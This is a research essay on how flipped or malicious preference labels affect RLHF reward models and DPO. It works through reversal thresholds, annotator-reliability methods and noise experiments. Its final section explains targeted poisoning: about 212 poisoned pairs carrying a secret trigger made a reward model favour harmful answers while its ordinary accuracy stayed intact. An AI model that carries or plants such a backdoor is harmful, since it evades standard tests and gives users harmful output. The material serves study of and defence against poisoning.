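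A reward model may also pool far more labels than any ordinary crowd vote. Suppose every honest annotator prefers answering a question to dodging it, and the same simple reward model has to learn that preference. With 1,000 relevant pairs, it learns that answering is better with a probability of 99.9 percent at a flip rate of 45 percent, 90 percent at 48 percent and only 10 percent at 52 percent. With 100,000 pairs, the probability falls from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent between flip rates of 49.5 and 50.5 percent. If real reward models pooled labels this thoroughly, they would collapse more abruptly than crowd labeling does.

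### Which pairs reverse first

The flip rate depends on how accurate people are as well as on how many of them are malicious. Suppose honest annotators are right about a pair with probability a, while malicious annotators supply a share f of the labels and always choose the worse response. A label is then correct with probability a(1 − f), which is below one half when

f > 1 − 1/(2a)

If malicious annotators are never right, the general formula gives a reversal threshold of 50 percent malicious labels when honest annotators always recognize the better response. The threshold falls to one third when honest annotators are right 75 percent of the time, about 21 percent when they are right 63 percent of the time, and 9 percent when they are right 55 percent of the time.

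Hard pairs therefore reverse first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, honest accuracy depends on the difference d between the two rewards, and the threshold becomes

f* = (1 − exp(−d)) / 2

Malicious annotators would have to make up 48 percent of the pool to reverse the majority preference between two responses whose rewards differ by 3, but only 9 percent if the rewards differ by 0.2. A small share of malicious annotators could therefore reverse the close comparisons in a dataset without reversing the obvious ones.

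The spread of thresholds also makes the collapse more gradual. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy, moderate and hard pairs, which honest annotators label correctly 95, 75 and 55 percent of the time. Even with perfect pooling within each group, the hard pairs reverse at 9 percent malicious labels, the moderate ones at 33 percent and the easy ones at 47 percent. Accuracy therefore drops from 100 percent to 67, then 33, then zero. If difficulty varied continuously, accuracy would decline smoothly.

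To always choose the worse response, however, saboteurs must always know which response is better. On a pair that honest annotators judge correctly only 55 percent of the time, they would have to be far more reliable than everyone else. Someone who has merely misread the instructions judges the responses as an honest annotator would, then picks the opposite one. If honest annotators are right with probability a, this person is right with probability 1 − a. With confused annotators of this kind, easy and hard pairs therefore reverse at the same point, and only when the confused annotators supply as many labels as the honest ones.

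The 1 − 1/(2a) formula is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast. It applies when the malicious annotators are experts or have an answer key.

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, simulated saboteurs of this kind. They gave 200 objects random quality weights between 1 and 100 and collected 100 votes on each pair they compared. Honest voters followed the Bradley-Terry model, and malicious voters always chose the object with the lower weight. Rank-Centrality, a standard method for building a ranking from such votes, treated all voters alike. When about 30 percent of voters were malicious, its ranking had almost no correlation with the true one. With these weights, honest voters pick the better of two random objects about 69 percent of the time. At that accuracy, the formula gives a threshold of 28 percent, which is close to the simulated result even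 though the formula ignores differences between pairs.

A reversal at 30 percent is a weakness of plain pooling that better methods can avoid. Datar and colleagues designed an algorithm that has each voter compare one object with several others and discards voters whose answers, taken together, lie far from the median. They proved that it works for any malicious share below one half, even if the malicious voters collude and know how everyone else voted. In the simulations, its error was roughly half that of Rank-Centrality.

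When half the voters are malicious, no algorithm can succeed on every possible ranking. If the honest half follows one ranking and the malicious half follows another, the votes would be the same with the roles reversed.

The guarantee for when fewer than half of voters are malicious does not carry over to typical preference data, because it requires many votes per pair. With 200 objects and 40 percent malicious voters, the proof requires more than 4,700 votes on every pair. In simulations, 100 votes per pair were enough, but only after Datar and colleagues loosened the rule for discarding voters. Under the original rule, the algorithm would have discarded no voters unless there were more than 10²¹ objects.

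Close pairs remained hard to order correctly in a test on real data, in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. Removing suspicious voters improved the order of the final ranking only slightly. Datar and colleagues attribute this to several kinds being similarly popular. For any two of the five kinds they single out, the formula gives a reversal threshold of 17 percent or less.

### What one label per pair hides

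The detectability condition of Karger and colleagues, (l − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1, cannot hold for a typical preference dataset. Each pair has only one label (l = 1), so the left side is zero. With one label per pair, their algorithm also gives every annotator a reliability score of zero.

The Dawid-Skene method fails in a more misleading way when each example has only one label. As Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, the method starts from the majority answer, which in this case is the only label. Every annotator therefore agrees with the presumed truth every time, and the method rates them all as perfect, even if the dataset is full of reversed labels.

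Even a little overlap would help, because preference annotators often label many pairs. Suppose each person labels 1,000 pairs and 5 percent of all pairs get a second label. About 9.5 percent of labels would then share a pair with another person's label, so each annotator's work would connect to about 95 labels from other people. By the logic of the condition above, q must exceed 1/√95, or about 0.10, which is the quality of a crowd in which everyone is right 66 percent of the time. This estimate is rough because Karger and colleagues assumed the same number of labels for every item. Such overlap could sort annotators into two groups without showing which group is right.

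Even when no two annotators judge the same pair, they can be compared through pairs that have something in common, most simply a shared response. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to C, a third who prefers C to A disagrees with the ranking their choices imply.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use such connections to estimate rewards and annotators' competence together, without any gold questions. In their model, annotator s prefers response A to response B with probability

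σ(β_s(r(A) − r(B)))

The competence β_s is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for an adversary. They report that their algorithm outperformed several others on real and simulated data and handled large numbers of guessers and adversaries well.

As with crowd labels, two opposite rankings fit the data equally well under this model. Shejole and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by a constant and dividing all competences by it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a constant of −1 reverses the ranking. Choosing between the two rankings again requires an assumption about the crowd, such as that most people are competent.

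A language model's response seldom appears in more than one pair, so annotators have to be compared by the features of the responses they prefer. If a neural network scores each item from its content, as in the methods mentioned earlier that Ibrahim and colleagues review, an annotator who keeps preferring evasive replies stands out from annotators who keep preferring direct ones, even if they never saw the same prompts.

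Khetan and colleagues applied this idea to images with one label each. They first train a model on the raw labels and treat its predictions as provisionally correct. They then estimate each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with the predictions, retrain the model with more weight on reliable labels, and repeat. They tested the procedure on two image collections with simulated annotators and one with real annotators. They found that when the budget is fixed and unlabeled images cost almost nothing, it is best to label as many images as possible once each. This gives some support to how developers collect preference data, as long as most labels are good.

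To apply the procedure to preferences, suppose a first reward model ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly, honest annotators are right 80 percent of the time, and malicious ones are right 20 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, an honest annotator agrees with the model on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of pairs, and a malicious one on 26 percent. A hundred pairs per person are enough to tell them apart. But if malicious labels dominate and the first model is right on only 10 percent of pairs, honest annotators agree with it on 26 percent of pairs and malicious ones on 74 percent. Retraining then gives the honest annotators' labels even less influence.

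The procedure also fails if the network memorizes its training labels. It would then agree with every annotator on every pair, so they would all look perfect again. To avoid this, the developers would have to compare each annotator's labels with the network's predictions on pairs it had not trained on.

It is even possible to do without annotators' identities. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own reliability weight w, the probability that the label has the right direction. The probability of the observed label is

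1/2 + (w − 1/2)m

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the model agrees with the label. This is the flip-rate formula with e = 1 − w. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of one half makes the pair uninformative, and a weight below one half reverses it.

If every comparison had its own free weight, the model could fit any set of labels. It can learn a definite preference only if most comparisons are assumed to be reliable and a penalty limits how many labels it can discount. When no one else has labeled the same pair, the method therefore depends on the same assumption about the majority as the methods for crowd labels.

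### Crowd methods tested on preferences

Methods designed for crowd labels have improved preference learning in experiments, which supports the view that the two kinds of data have the same structure. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) used preferences between short clips of simulated robots' movements to train the robots to walk and run. Simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people judged every pair of clips, and most members had error rates between 15 and 40 percent.

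The method first computes the covariance of each pair of people's answers, which measures how strongly they vary together. If their mistakes are independent, the covariance is roughly proportional to the product of their reliability scores, as in the earlier example with three annotators. The leading eigenvector of the matrix of covariances then gives these scores up to a common factor, and the method uses them as weights in a vote.

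The weighted vote was more accurate than majority vote in about 90 percent of 300 simulated crowds. The improvement was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points and was larger in crowds whose members differed more in accuracy. In one crowd of 15, where the labels improved by about 4 points, the robots also performed better on all three tasks. In another crowd, where the two votes were about equally accurate, the robots' performance differed much less.

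Chhan and colleagues also tested crowds whose members wanted different things. In a crowd of 150, 110 people preferred a robot that moved forward fast and 40 preferred one that jumped high. Early in training, the weights alone separated the two groups almost perfectly. Later the robot learned to do both at once, the groups stopped disagreeing, and the weights no longer separated them.

The 40 people who liked jumping were not malicious, but their labels looked much like those of annotators who reverse their answers. The method treats them as the minority because Chhan and colleagues assume that most of the crowd shares the intended goal. If the group sizes had been swapped, the same calculation would have trained the robot to jump. Chhan and colleagues did not test a crowd in which most people had the wrong goal, so the experiment is consistent with a reversal at one half but does not demonstrate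 one. It also relied on everyone labeling every pair, and developers collect most preference data very differently.

Huang and colleagues adapted the Dawid-Skene approach to language models in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Annotators can choose the first response, the second response or a tie, and RGPO estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator over these three answers. It uses the matrices to infer which response is better, drops the pairs inferred to be ties, and trains on the rest with DPO or a similar method. Pairs on which reliable annotators agree get more weight, but a pair that divides annotators evenly still gets at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

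MultiPref has four labels per pair and an average of about 184 labels per annotator, which is enough overlap for such estimates. If the work had been divided evenly, the detectability condition would require a q of only about 0.04, which corresponds to a crowd that is right 60 percent of the time.

MultiPref's annotators had an average estimated reliability of 0.65, compared with 0.33 for picking at random among the three answers. Huang and colleagues found that some annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because those annotators had labeled very few pairs.

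Training on the inferred labels helped in most cases. The table shows results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4 on difficult requests. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use the fixed copy of the original model.

| Model and dataset | Training method | Win rate without RGPO | Win rate with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% |
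| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | DPO | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% |

The largest improvement recovered only part of the win rate lost in training. Llama-3-8B had a win rate of 36.9 percent before any of this training, and its win rate after SimPO on HelpSteer2 was lower, even with RGPO.

Estimating reliability probably explains only part of the gains. RGPO also removed many doubtful pairs from training, because it classified 29 percent of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent when all annotators counted equally. When Huang and colleagues instead removed the pairs for which annotators reported the least confidence, the win rate of Llama-3-8B with DPO rose from 43.7 to 45.2 percent, about half of RGPO's improvement.

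The main experiments used the datasets' own annotators and added no malicious ones. They show that differences in annotator reliability matter in real preference data, but the conditions were far from those that would cause a reversal.

### What the argument leaves open

If preference labels are flipped at random, a reward model trained at a flip rate of 50 percent should be right half the time on average, because preferences and their opposites are symmetric. By the same symmetry, its accuracies at flip rates equally far from 50 percent, such as 30 and 70 percent, should add up to 100 percent. Many curves meet both conditions, so symmetry alone doesn't determine how accuracy falls as the flip rate approaches 50 percent.

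The simple model that learns a single feature from 100,000 pairs stays almost perfectly accurate up to a flip rate of 49.5 percent and then collapses. A model that memorizes every pair separately reproduces each label as given, so its accuracy on the pairs it trained on falls in a straight line from 100 percent to zero as the flip rate rises. At a flip rate of 30 percent, it is right on 70 percent of them. A real reward model learns some features that many prompts share and some peculiarities of individual pairs, so its behavior could be anywhere between these two extremes.

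At a flip rate of 30 percent, 60,000 pairs carry roughly as much information as 10,000 clean ones. Whether that loss noticeably lowers accuracy depends on the network and the task. If 10,000 clean pairs are already enough for nearly full accuracy, the flips will have little effect. If the model would still have been improving rapidly at that size, accuracy will fall well before the flip rate gets near one half. The derivations give the flip rate at which the reversal occurs, but finding out how a trained network behaves below that rate requires experiments that flip real labels and retrain the model.

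## The case that reward models decline gradually, and what accuracy hides

Random mistakes may harm reward models much less than the comparison with crowd labels suggests. A reward model learns from tens of thousands of pairs, and labels reversed at random push it in no consistent direction, so most of their effects should cancel. On this view, accuracy stays close to what it would be with clean labels until nearly half the labels are wrong.

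### Accuracy as the flip rate rises

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) provided early evidence for this view in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They reversed a random share of the labels in each of four public preference datasets, then trained reward models on each dataset, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that the reversals had no effect on performance until 30 to 40 percent of the labels were wrong.

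Their measurements show more of a decline than that. At a flip rate of 30 percent, the reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90 percent. These percentages understate the damage, because a coin toss is right half the time. If a reward model is right on 70 percent of pairs after clean training, a coin toss has 71 percent of that accuracy. A model that keeps 79 percent is right on about 55 percent of pairs and has lost roughly three quarters of its lead over chance, while one that keeps 95 percent has lost less than a fifth.

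In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested noise levels up to fully random labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better), using an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that accounts for the strength of each preference. To add noise, they replaced some labels with random ones from the same scale. As with annotators who guess, replacing a quarter of the labels at random weakens the signal about as much as flipping an eighth of them.

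| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are collections of response pairs in which the better response is known. On RewardBench, each of the first three increases in the share of random labels lowered average accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, and the last lowered it by 19. The averages are more reliable than the results for single categories, which are erratic. For example, accuracy on reasoning rose from 62 to 72 percent as the share of random labels went from half to three quarters.

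Afsharrad and colleagues found that moving labels up or down by one level hardly mattered, even when they moved every label. We can infer little about flipped labels from this, because a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference.

In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) compared a Bradley-Terry reward model with a generative one, which writes an assessment of each response against a set of criteria and then scores the response. The Bradley-Terry model's best accuracy on RewardBench declined steadily as the share of flipped labels rose to 10 and then 20 percent, and its accuracy fell to chance at 50 percent. The generative model's best accuracy was slightly higher with 10 to 20 percent of labels flipped than with none. At 50 percent, its accuracy dropped and then partly recovered.

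When half the labels are flipped, they contain no information about which response is better, so the recovery must have come from what the generative model had already learned. Qwen3-8B, one of the language models that Jian and colleagues started from, scored 78 percent on RewardBench before this training. A Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, starts with a new output layer whose weights favor neither direction. The symmetry between preferences and their opposites may therefore hold less strictly for generative reward models. Prior knowledge doesn't always prevent collapse, though, since a more standard generative model in the same study still collapsed at a 50 percent flip rate.

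There is also some evidence that more data can make up for random mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that a scaling trend seen with error-free labels persisted when 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels were wrong. Its theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

### What flipped labels cost

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the decline in more detail. Wu randomly reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Training went through the data only once, which limits memorization. Wu ran each condition five times with the smaller model and three times with the larger one, and tested every trained model on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

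The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61 percent at a flip rate of 30 percent, and it fell to chance at 50 percent. The losses closely follow the flip-rate formula in the previous section. By that formula, a dataset with 30 percent of its labels flipped is about as useful as a clean dataset a sixth of its size. The last column shows the losses the formula gives if each halving of the data lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, a figure chosen to fit the results.

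| Flip rate | Equivalent cut in data | Measured loss of accuracy | Loss at 1.7 points per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6-fold | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 2.8-fold | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 6-fold | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 40% | 25-fold | not tested | 7.9 points |
| 45% | 100-fold | not tested | 11.3 points |
| 50% | no information left | 17.4 points | all remaining accuracy above chance |

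Three measurements are too few to confirm the pattern, but a loss of 1.7 points per halving is plausible. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of a 1.1-point gain each time a dataset of summaries doubles, and they measured gains of 2.4 to 4.7 points from doubling the dataset that benefited most.

If the pattern holds, raising the share of flipped labels from 45% to 50% lowers accuracy by about 6 points, more than raising it from 0% to 30% does. The accuracy curve looks flat at first because the first flips only undo the last few doublings of data, which add little accuracy to a reward model. A larger dataset should keep the curve flat for longer and make the final drop steeper, much as additional votes do in crowd-labeling.

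The flip rates in this experiment understate how many labels were wrong, because the original data already contained mistakes. If a fifth of the labels were wrong beforehand, flipping 30 percent at random would bring the total to 38 percent rather than 50, because some flips would correct old mistakes. Mistakes in the test labels also make accuracy losses look smaller. With a fifth of those labels wrong, a perfect reward model would score only 80 percent, and a true loss of 7.5 points would show up as 4.5.

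DPO gives a similar result. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) used it to train a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on Anthropic's data. The trained model's probabilities imply a reward for every response. These rewards ranked 63.3 percent of test pairs correctly when the model was trained on the original labels, and 57.0 percent when 40 percent of the training labels were flipped at random.

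The next table compares the three experiments by the share of the accuracy lead over chance that remains after labels are flipped. The last column shows the straight-line decline expected from pure memorization. Perfect pooling would keep 100 percent of the lead at every flip rate below one half.

| Flip rate | Training data and model | Lead over chance kept | Straight-line decline |
|---|---|---|---|
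| 10% | Anthropic data, 86 million parameters | 95% | 80% |
| 12.5% | HelpSteer2, 8 billion parameters | 89% | 75% |
| 20% | Anthropic data, 86 million parameters | 86% | 60% |
| 25% | HelpSteer2, 8 billion parameters | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | Anthropic data, 86 million parameters | 74% | 40% |
| 37.5% | HelpSteer2, 8 billion parameters | 65% | 25% |
| 40% | Anthropic data, 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 53% | 20% |

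The experiments used different models and test sets, but their results fall along almost the same curve. The curve lies well above the straight line, so the models pool labels across pairs. But they pool imperfectly, since about half of the lead is gone by a flip rate of 40 percent.

### What accuracy leaves out

A small change in accuracy can hide many changed rankings. At a flip rate of 10 percent, Wu's smaller model ranked 11 percent of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower. About 6 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5 percent from wrong to right. At a flip rate of 30 percent, the two models ranked 20 percent of pairs differently. Retraining with a different random seed would probably cause some of these differences even without flips.

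As more labels are flipped, the reward margin shrinks much sooner than accuracy does. Wu estimates that the average margin halves at a flip rate of 16 percent in the smaller model and 33 percent in the larger one. Much of this decline is what correct training should produce, since random flips shrink the best-fitting margins without changing which response ranks higher, though Wu treats it as a hidden loss of signal.

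Under the Bradley-Terry formula, small margins should halve at a flip rate of 25 percent, and large margins should halve earlier. A margin of 3, for example, should halve at about 15 percent. The smaller model's result fits this well. The larger model's margins shrank more slowly than the formula implies, which Wu takes as a sign that larger models may be more robust. The larger model may instead have been overconfident, with margins too wide for labels that were so often wrong.

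Shen and colleagues also found that flipping labels mainly made their reward models less certain. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the preferred response would win moved toward 50 percent. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, flipping 30 percent of the labels lowered the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.09. The model trained on the original labels had been overconfident, and the flips partly corrected this.

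Whether a smaller margin does harm depends on how developers use the rewards. If they only compare responses, the scale of the rewards makes no difference. In reinforcement learning, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, so the model learns less from the same training. Developers can correct this by rescaling the rewards, but that cannot repair rankings that have changed.

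Some of the ranking changes appear to follow response length. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30 percent. At 50 percent, the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses, was 0.39. Labels flipped at that rate are random with respect to length, so the tendency to reward longer responses probably came from the language model or the training procedure. Such tendencies influence the rankings more as the labels become less informative.

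Wu also tested how well corrupted reward models choose responses. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used reward models trained at different flip rates to select among them, and scored the selected responses with a reward model trained on the original labels. With no labels flipped, selection improved the score by 0.335 reward points over a random choice. This improvement shrank as the flip rate rose and was practically zero at 50 percent. Because the scores came from a reward model, the test measures agreement with a model trained on the original labels rather than with people.

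The corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising with N, the number of responses they chose among, even at a flip rate of 50 percent. Wu calls this an "illusion of optimization," but arithmetic guarantees it, since the highest of 64 numbers is at least as high as the highest of the first eight, even if the numbers are random. A reward that rises with N is therefore no evidence that the chosen responses are better.

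Wu could detect a flip rate of 10 percent by comparing five corrupted models with five clean ones. A developer with a single dataset of unknown quality has no clean model to compare against, and an accuracy of 64 percent could result from either flipped labels or a hard task.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Averaging removes only mistakes unrelated to the content of the pairs. Wu tested this by reversing 30 percent of the labels in two other ways, first on the pairs with the highest reward margins, where the better response is clearest, and then on the pairs with the lowest margins.

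Reversing the closest pairs nearly wiped out the signal in both reward models, while reversing the clearest pairs left most of it intact. In the smaller model, reversing the closest pairs changed the ranking of 40 percent of test pairs, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random (44 percent). Reversing the clearest pairs changed 23 percent, only slightly more than random flips at the same rate. Wu suggests that the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs.

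A simple pooling model predicts the opposite. Suppose a reward model learns the weight of a single feature, and the differences between responses on that feature follow a bell curve. The clearest 30 percent of pairs, those with the largest differences, then supply about 58 percent of the initial gradient on the weight, and the closest 30 percent supply about 7 percent. Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs would therefore reverse the whole ranking, while reversing them on the closest pairs would have little effect.

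Real reward models must combine pairs in a more complicated way. Perhaps the clearest pairs differ in obvious ways that many other pairs share, so the remaining labels can offset the reversed ones. The features that decide close pairs may be rarer, which would leave few correct labels to offset the wrong ones. This wouldn't fully explain why the damage spread to so many test pairs. The result held for both models but only on one dataset, so it needs to be repeated on others.

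Flips that depend on length also do more damage than random ones. Cho, Kim and Kim selectively reversed labels so that the data favored shorter responses. At a flip rate of 40 percent, DPO's accuracy fell to 52.0 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for random flips. Dr.DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels, fell to 44.9 percent, so it was wrong more often than right even though 60 percent of the labels were correct.

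Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, used a more general rule. They computed a flip probability for each pair from features such as response length, then reversed every pair whose probability was above 80 percent. They adjusted the rule to reach the overall flip rate they wanted. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with larger differences between the preferred and rejected responses, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO fell almost linearly as the flip rate rose.

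| Flip rate | DPO accuracy, HH_Golden | Accuracy if the model learned the rule perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 80% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 70% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the model learns all its labels perfectly, including the rule that certain kinds of pair are reversed, and so gets exactly those kinds wrong in the test data. The measured accuracies are close to these values. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to average out mistakes, because every label for the affected kinds of pair was wrong. An overall flip rate of 20 percent can hide a complete reversal in a fifth of the data.

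### Do trained language models decline in the same way?

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early experiment on how flipped labels affect the language model trained on them. A 770-million-parameter model wrote pairs of summaries or conversational replies, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model labeled them, so the correct labels were known exactly. Gao and colleagues then flipped labels at rates from 5 to 50 percent, trained the smaller model with DPO, and had the reward model compare its new responses with those it gave before training.

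The win rate followed a curve much like that of reward-model accuracy. Below a flip rate of 30 percent, another 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a flip rate of 45 percent, when the trained model won more than half the comparisons. At 50 percent, where the preferences are random, it won less than half, so training had made the model worse. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point generally did not reduce the harm.

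Gao and colleagues also tried two kinds of noise that concentrated mistakes on close pairs, and at the same overall rate these did about as much harm as uniform flips. This seems to conflict with Wu's result for close pairs, but Wu reversed every close pair, which taught the reward model the wrong answer. With Gao and colleagues' noise, even the closest pairs had wrong labels no more than half the time, so their labels became uninformative.

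In other experiments, moderate flip rates did more damage. Cho, Kim and Kim trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with SimPO and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. Training raised the win rate from 17.1 to 32.1 percent with the original labels, but only to 25.1 percent with 20 percent of the labels flipped at random. The flips removed nearly half the improvement. At the same flip rate, Wu's smaller reward model lost only about a seventh of its lead over chance.

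Xu and colleagues found a much wider gap between ranking and writing. A model trained with DPO on the original HH_Golden labels wrote responses that beat the starting model's 87 percent of the time. When 10 percent of the labels were flipped by rule, the win rate fell to 34 percent, although the model still ranked 93.5 percent of test pairs correctly. Accuracy can stay high when the model's own responses get worse because it measures only how the model ranks responses that someone else has written. They attribute such drops in win rate to overfitting, which they say is worse when the preferred and rejected responses differ as much as they do in this dataset.

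The same model's win rate on UltraFeedback fell from 67 percent with no added flips to 56 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, then rose to 64 percent with 40 percent flipped. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 68 to 52 percent. Each win rate is based on about 1,000 prompts, too many for chance in the choice of prompts to explain the 8-point rise. More likely, the training runs differed or the AI judge favored some side effect of the flips.

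Cho, Ahn and Yun (*PLC-DPO*, 2026) compared several DPO variants designed for noisy labels. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each variant, with 5 to 30 percent of the labels flipped at random, and measured how often its responses beat those of a model trained by plain DPO on unflipped labels. As the flip rate rose, rDPO's win rate fell from 49 to 27 percent and Dr.DPO's fell from 51 to 34 percent. The win rate of their own method, PLC-DPO, which can reverse labels it classifies as wrong, fell from 67 to 62 percent.

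These results suggest that randomly flipping well under half of the labels can seriously harm a trained model, and that the training method makes a large difference. But they are imprecise, because the test has only 80 questions and each figure comes from a single training run. The choice of questions alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 5 points. The comparison also omits plain DPO trained on the flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much worse the standard method would have done.

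Gao and colleagues trained their model on pairs of its own responses, while Xu and colleagues used responses from other sources. This may be one reason their results differ, since a model trained on its own responses imitates less unfamiliar text. No experiment described here varies only the source of the responses.

### What experiments beyond 50 percent would show

For random flips, the evidence supports a slow decline in reward-model accuracy, followed by a steep drop as the flip rate approaches 50 percent. This is compatible with the argument that preference data collapses like crowd labels, because pooling produces this kind of curve. None of the experiments above goes past a flip rate of 50 percent, so they cover at most the first half of the collapse.

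Wu's smaller reward model was right on about 62 percent of pairs at a flip rate of 30 percent, so if the symmetry holds, it should be right on about 38 percent at a flip rate of 70 percent. That drop would be smaller than in crowd-labeling, where the accuracy of a majority vote among 20 annotators falls from 93 to 7 percent as the malicious share rises from 30 to 70 percent. The reward model's accuracy would fall less because it was right on only about two thirds of pairs to begin with.

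*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) shows formally, in a simplified setting, that restoring the flipped labels and flipping all the others instead produces exactly opposite rewards on every new pair. This symmetry also limits what developers can learn from the labels alone. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes a way to estimate the flip rate from preference labels, but the estimate is valid only when that rate is below one half.

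For a Bradley-Terry model with a new output layer, a run at a 70 percent flip rate would mostly confirm what is expected. It would be more informative for DPO and for generative reward models, which start from a language model that already produces some good responses or judgments. If such a model stayed above 50 percent accuracy at a flip rate of 55 or 60 percent, its earlier training would have moved the reversal point above a flip rate of 50 percent. Runs at flip rates between 40 and 60 percent, repeated with datasets of different sizes, would also show how steeply accuracy drops and whether more data makes the drop steeper.

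All of these experiments either spread the wrong labels evenly over the data or chose them by the content of the pairs. Real malicious annotators would reverse most of their own labels and none of anyone else's. Random flips cannot test the effect of this pattern, but reversing labels by annotator would. In the early Anthropic workforce, about 20 people produced some 80 percent of the data, so eight typical members of that group would have supplied about a third of all labels.

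If reward models pool labels across the whole dataset, reversing every label from those eight people should have the same effect as random flips at the same rate. But if each annotator tends to write about particular subjects, the reversed labels would be concentrated in those subjects. The model's rankings there could then reverse while its overall accuracy stayed fairly high, as with the rule-based flips that Xu and colleagues used.

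MultiPref would suit a small version of this experiment because it has 227 annotators and four labels per pair. Researchers could keep one label for each pair, reverse all the labels from a randomly chosen group of annotators, and compare the resulting reward model with one trained with the same number of labels flipped at random. They could also compare the model's predictions on pairs it hasn't seen with each annotator's labels to see whether the reversed annotators stand out.

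## The case that a small coordinated minority does harm long before half

Annotators who want a model to misbehave in one particular way only need to outvote the honest annotators on the relevant question. The reversal threshold of one half applies to labels on the same question, such as whether a direct answer is better than an evasive one. A few hundred malicious labels can therefore be a large majority on a question that honest annotators have barely labeled. On this view, a threshold for average accuracy is the wrong measure of the danger, because a model can stay accurate on ordinary prompts while doing what an attacker wants on a few others.

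Researchers call this targeted poisoning. It often relies on a trigger, a word or phrase that honest users rarely type. A model with this kind of "backdoor" behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger. Other attacks have no trigger and push the model toward a general tendency, such as writing longer answers.

### What a few percent of poisoned pairs can do

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran an early test on part of Anthropic's data, about 42,500 pairs in which annotators had chosen the less harmful response. They wanted a model that gives harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model still preferred the less harmful response.

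| Poisoned share | Poisoned pairs | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 430 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 212 poisoned pairs, the reward model preferred the more harmful response on most triggered prompts. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a standard test would have missed the attack. Completely reversing the model's preferences on triggered prompts would have lowered its accuracy there from 73.3 percent to 26.7 percent, and it came close to that when 5 percent of the data was poisoned. The attacker supplied every label on triggered prompts, so the ranking on those prompts reversed as it would in a dataset with a malicious majority.

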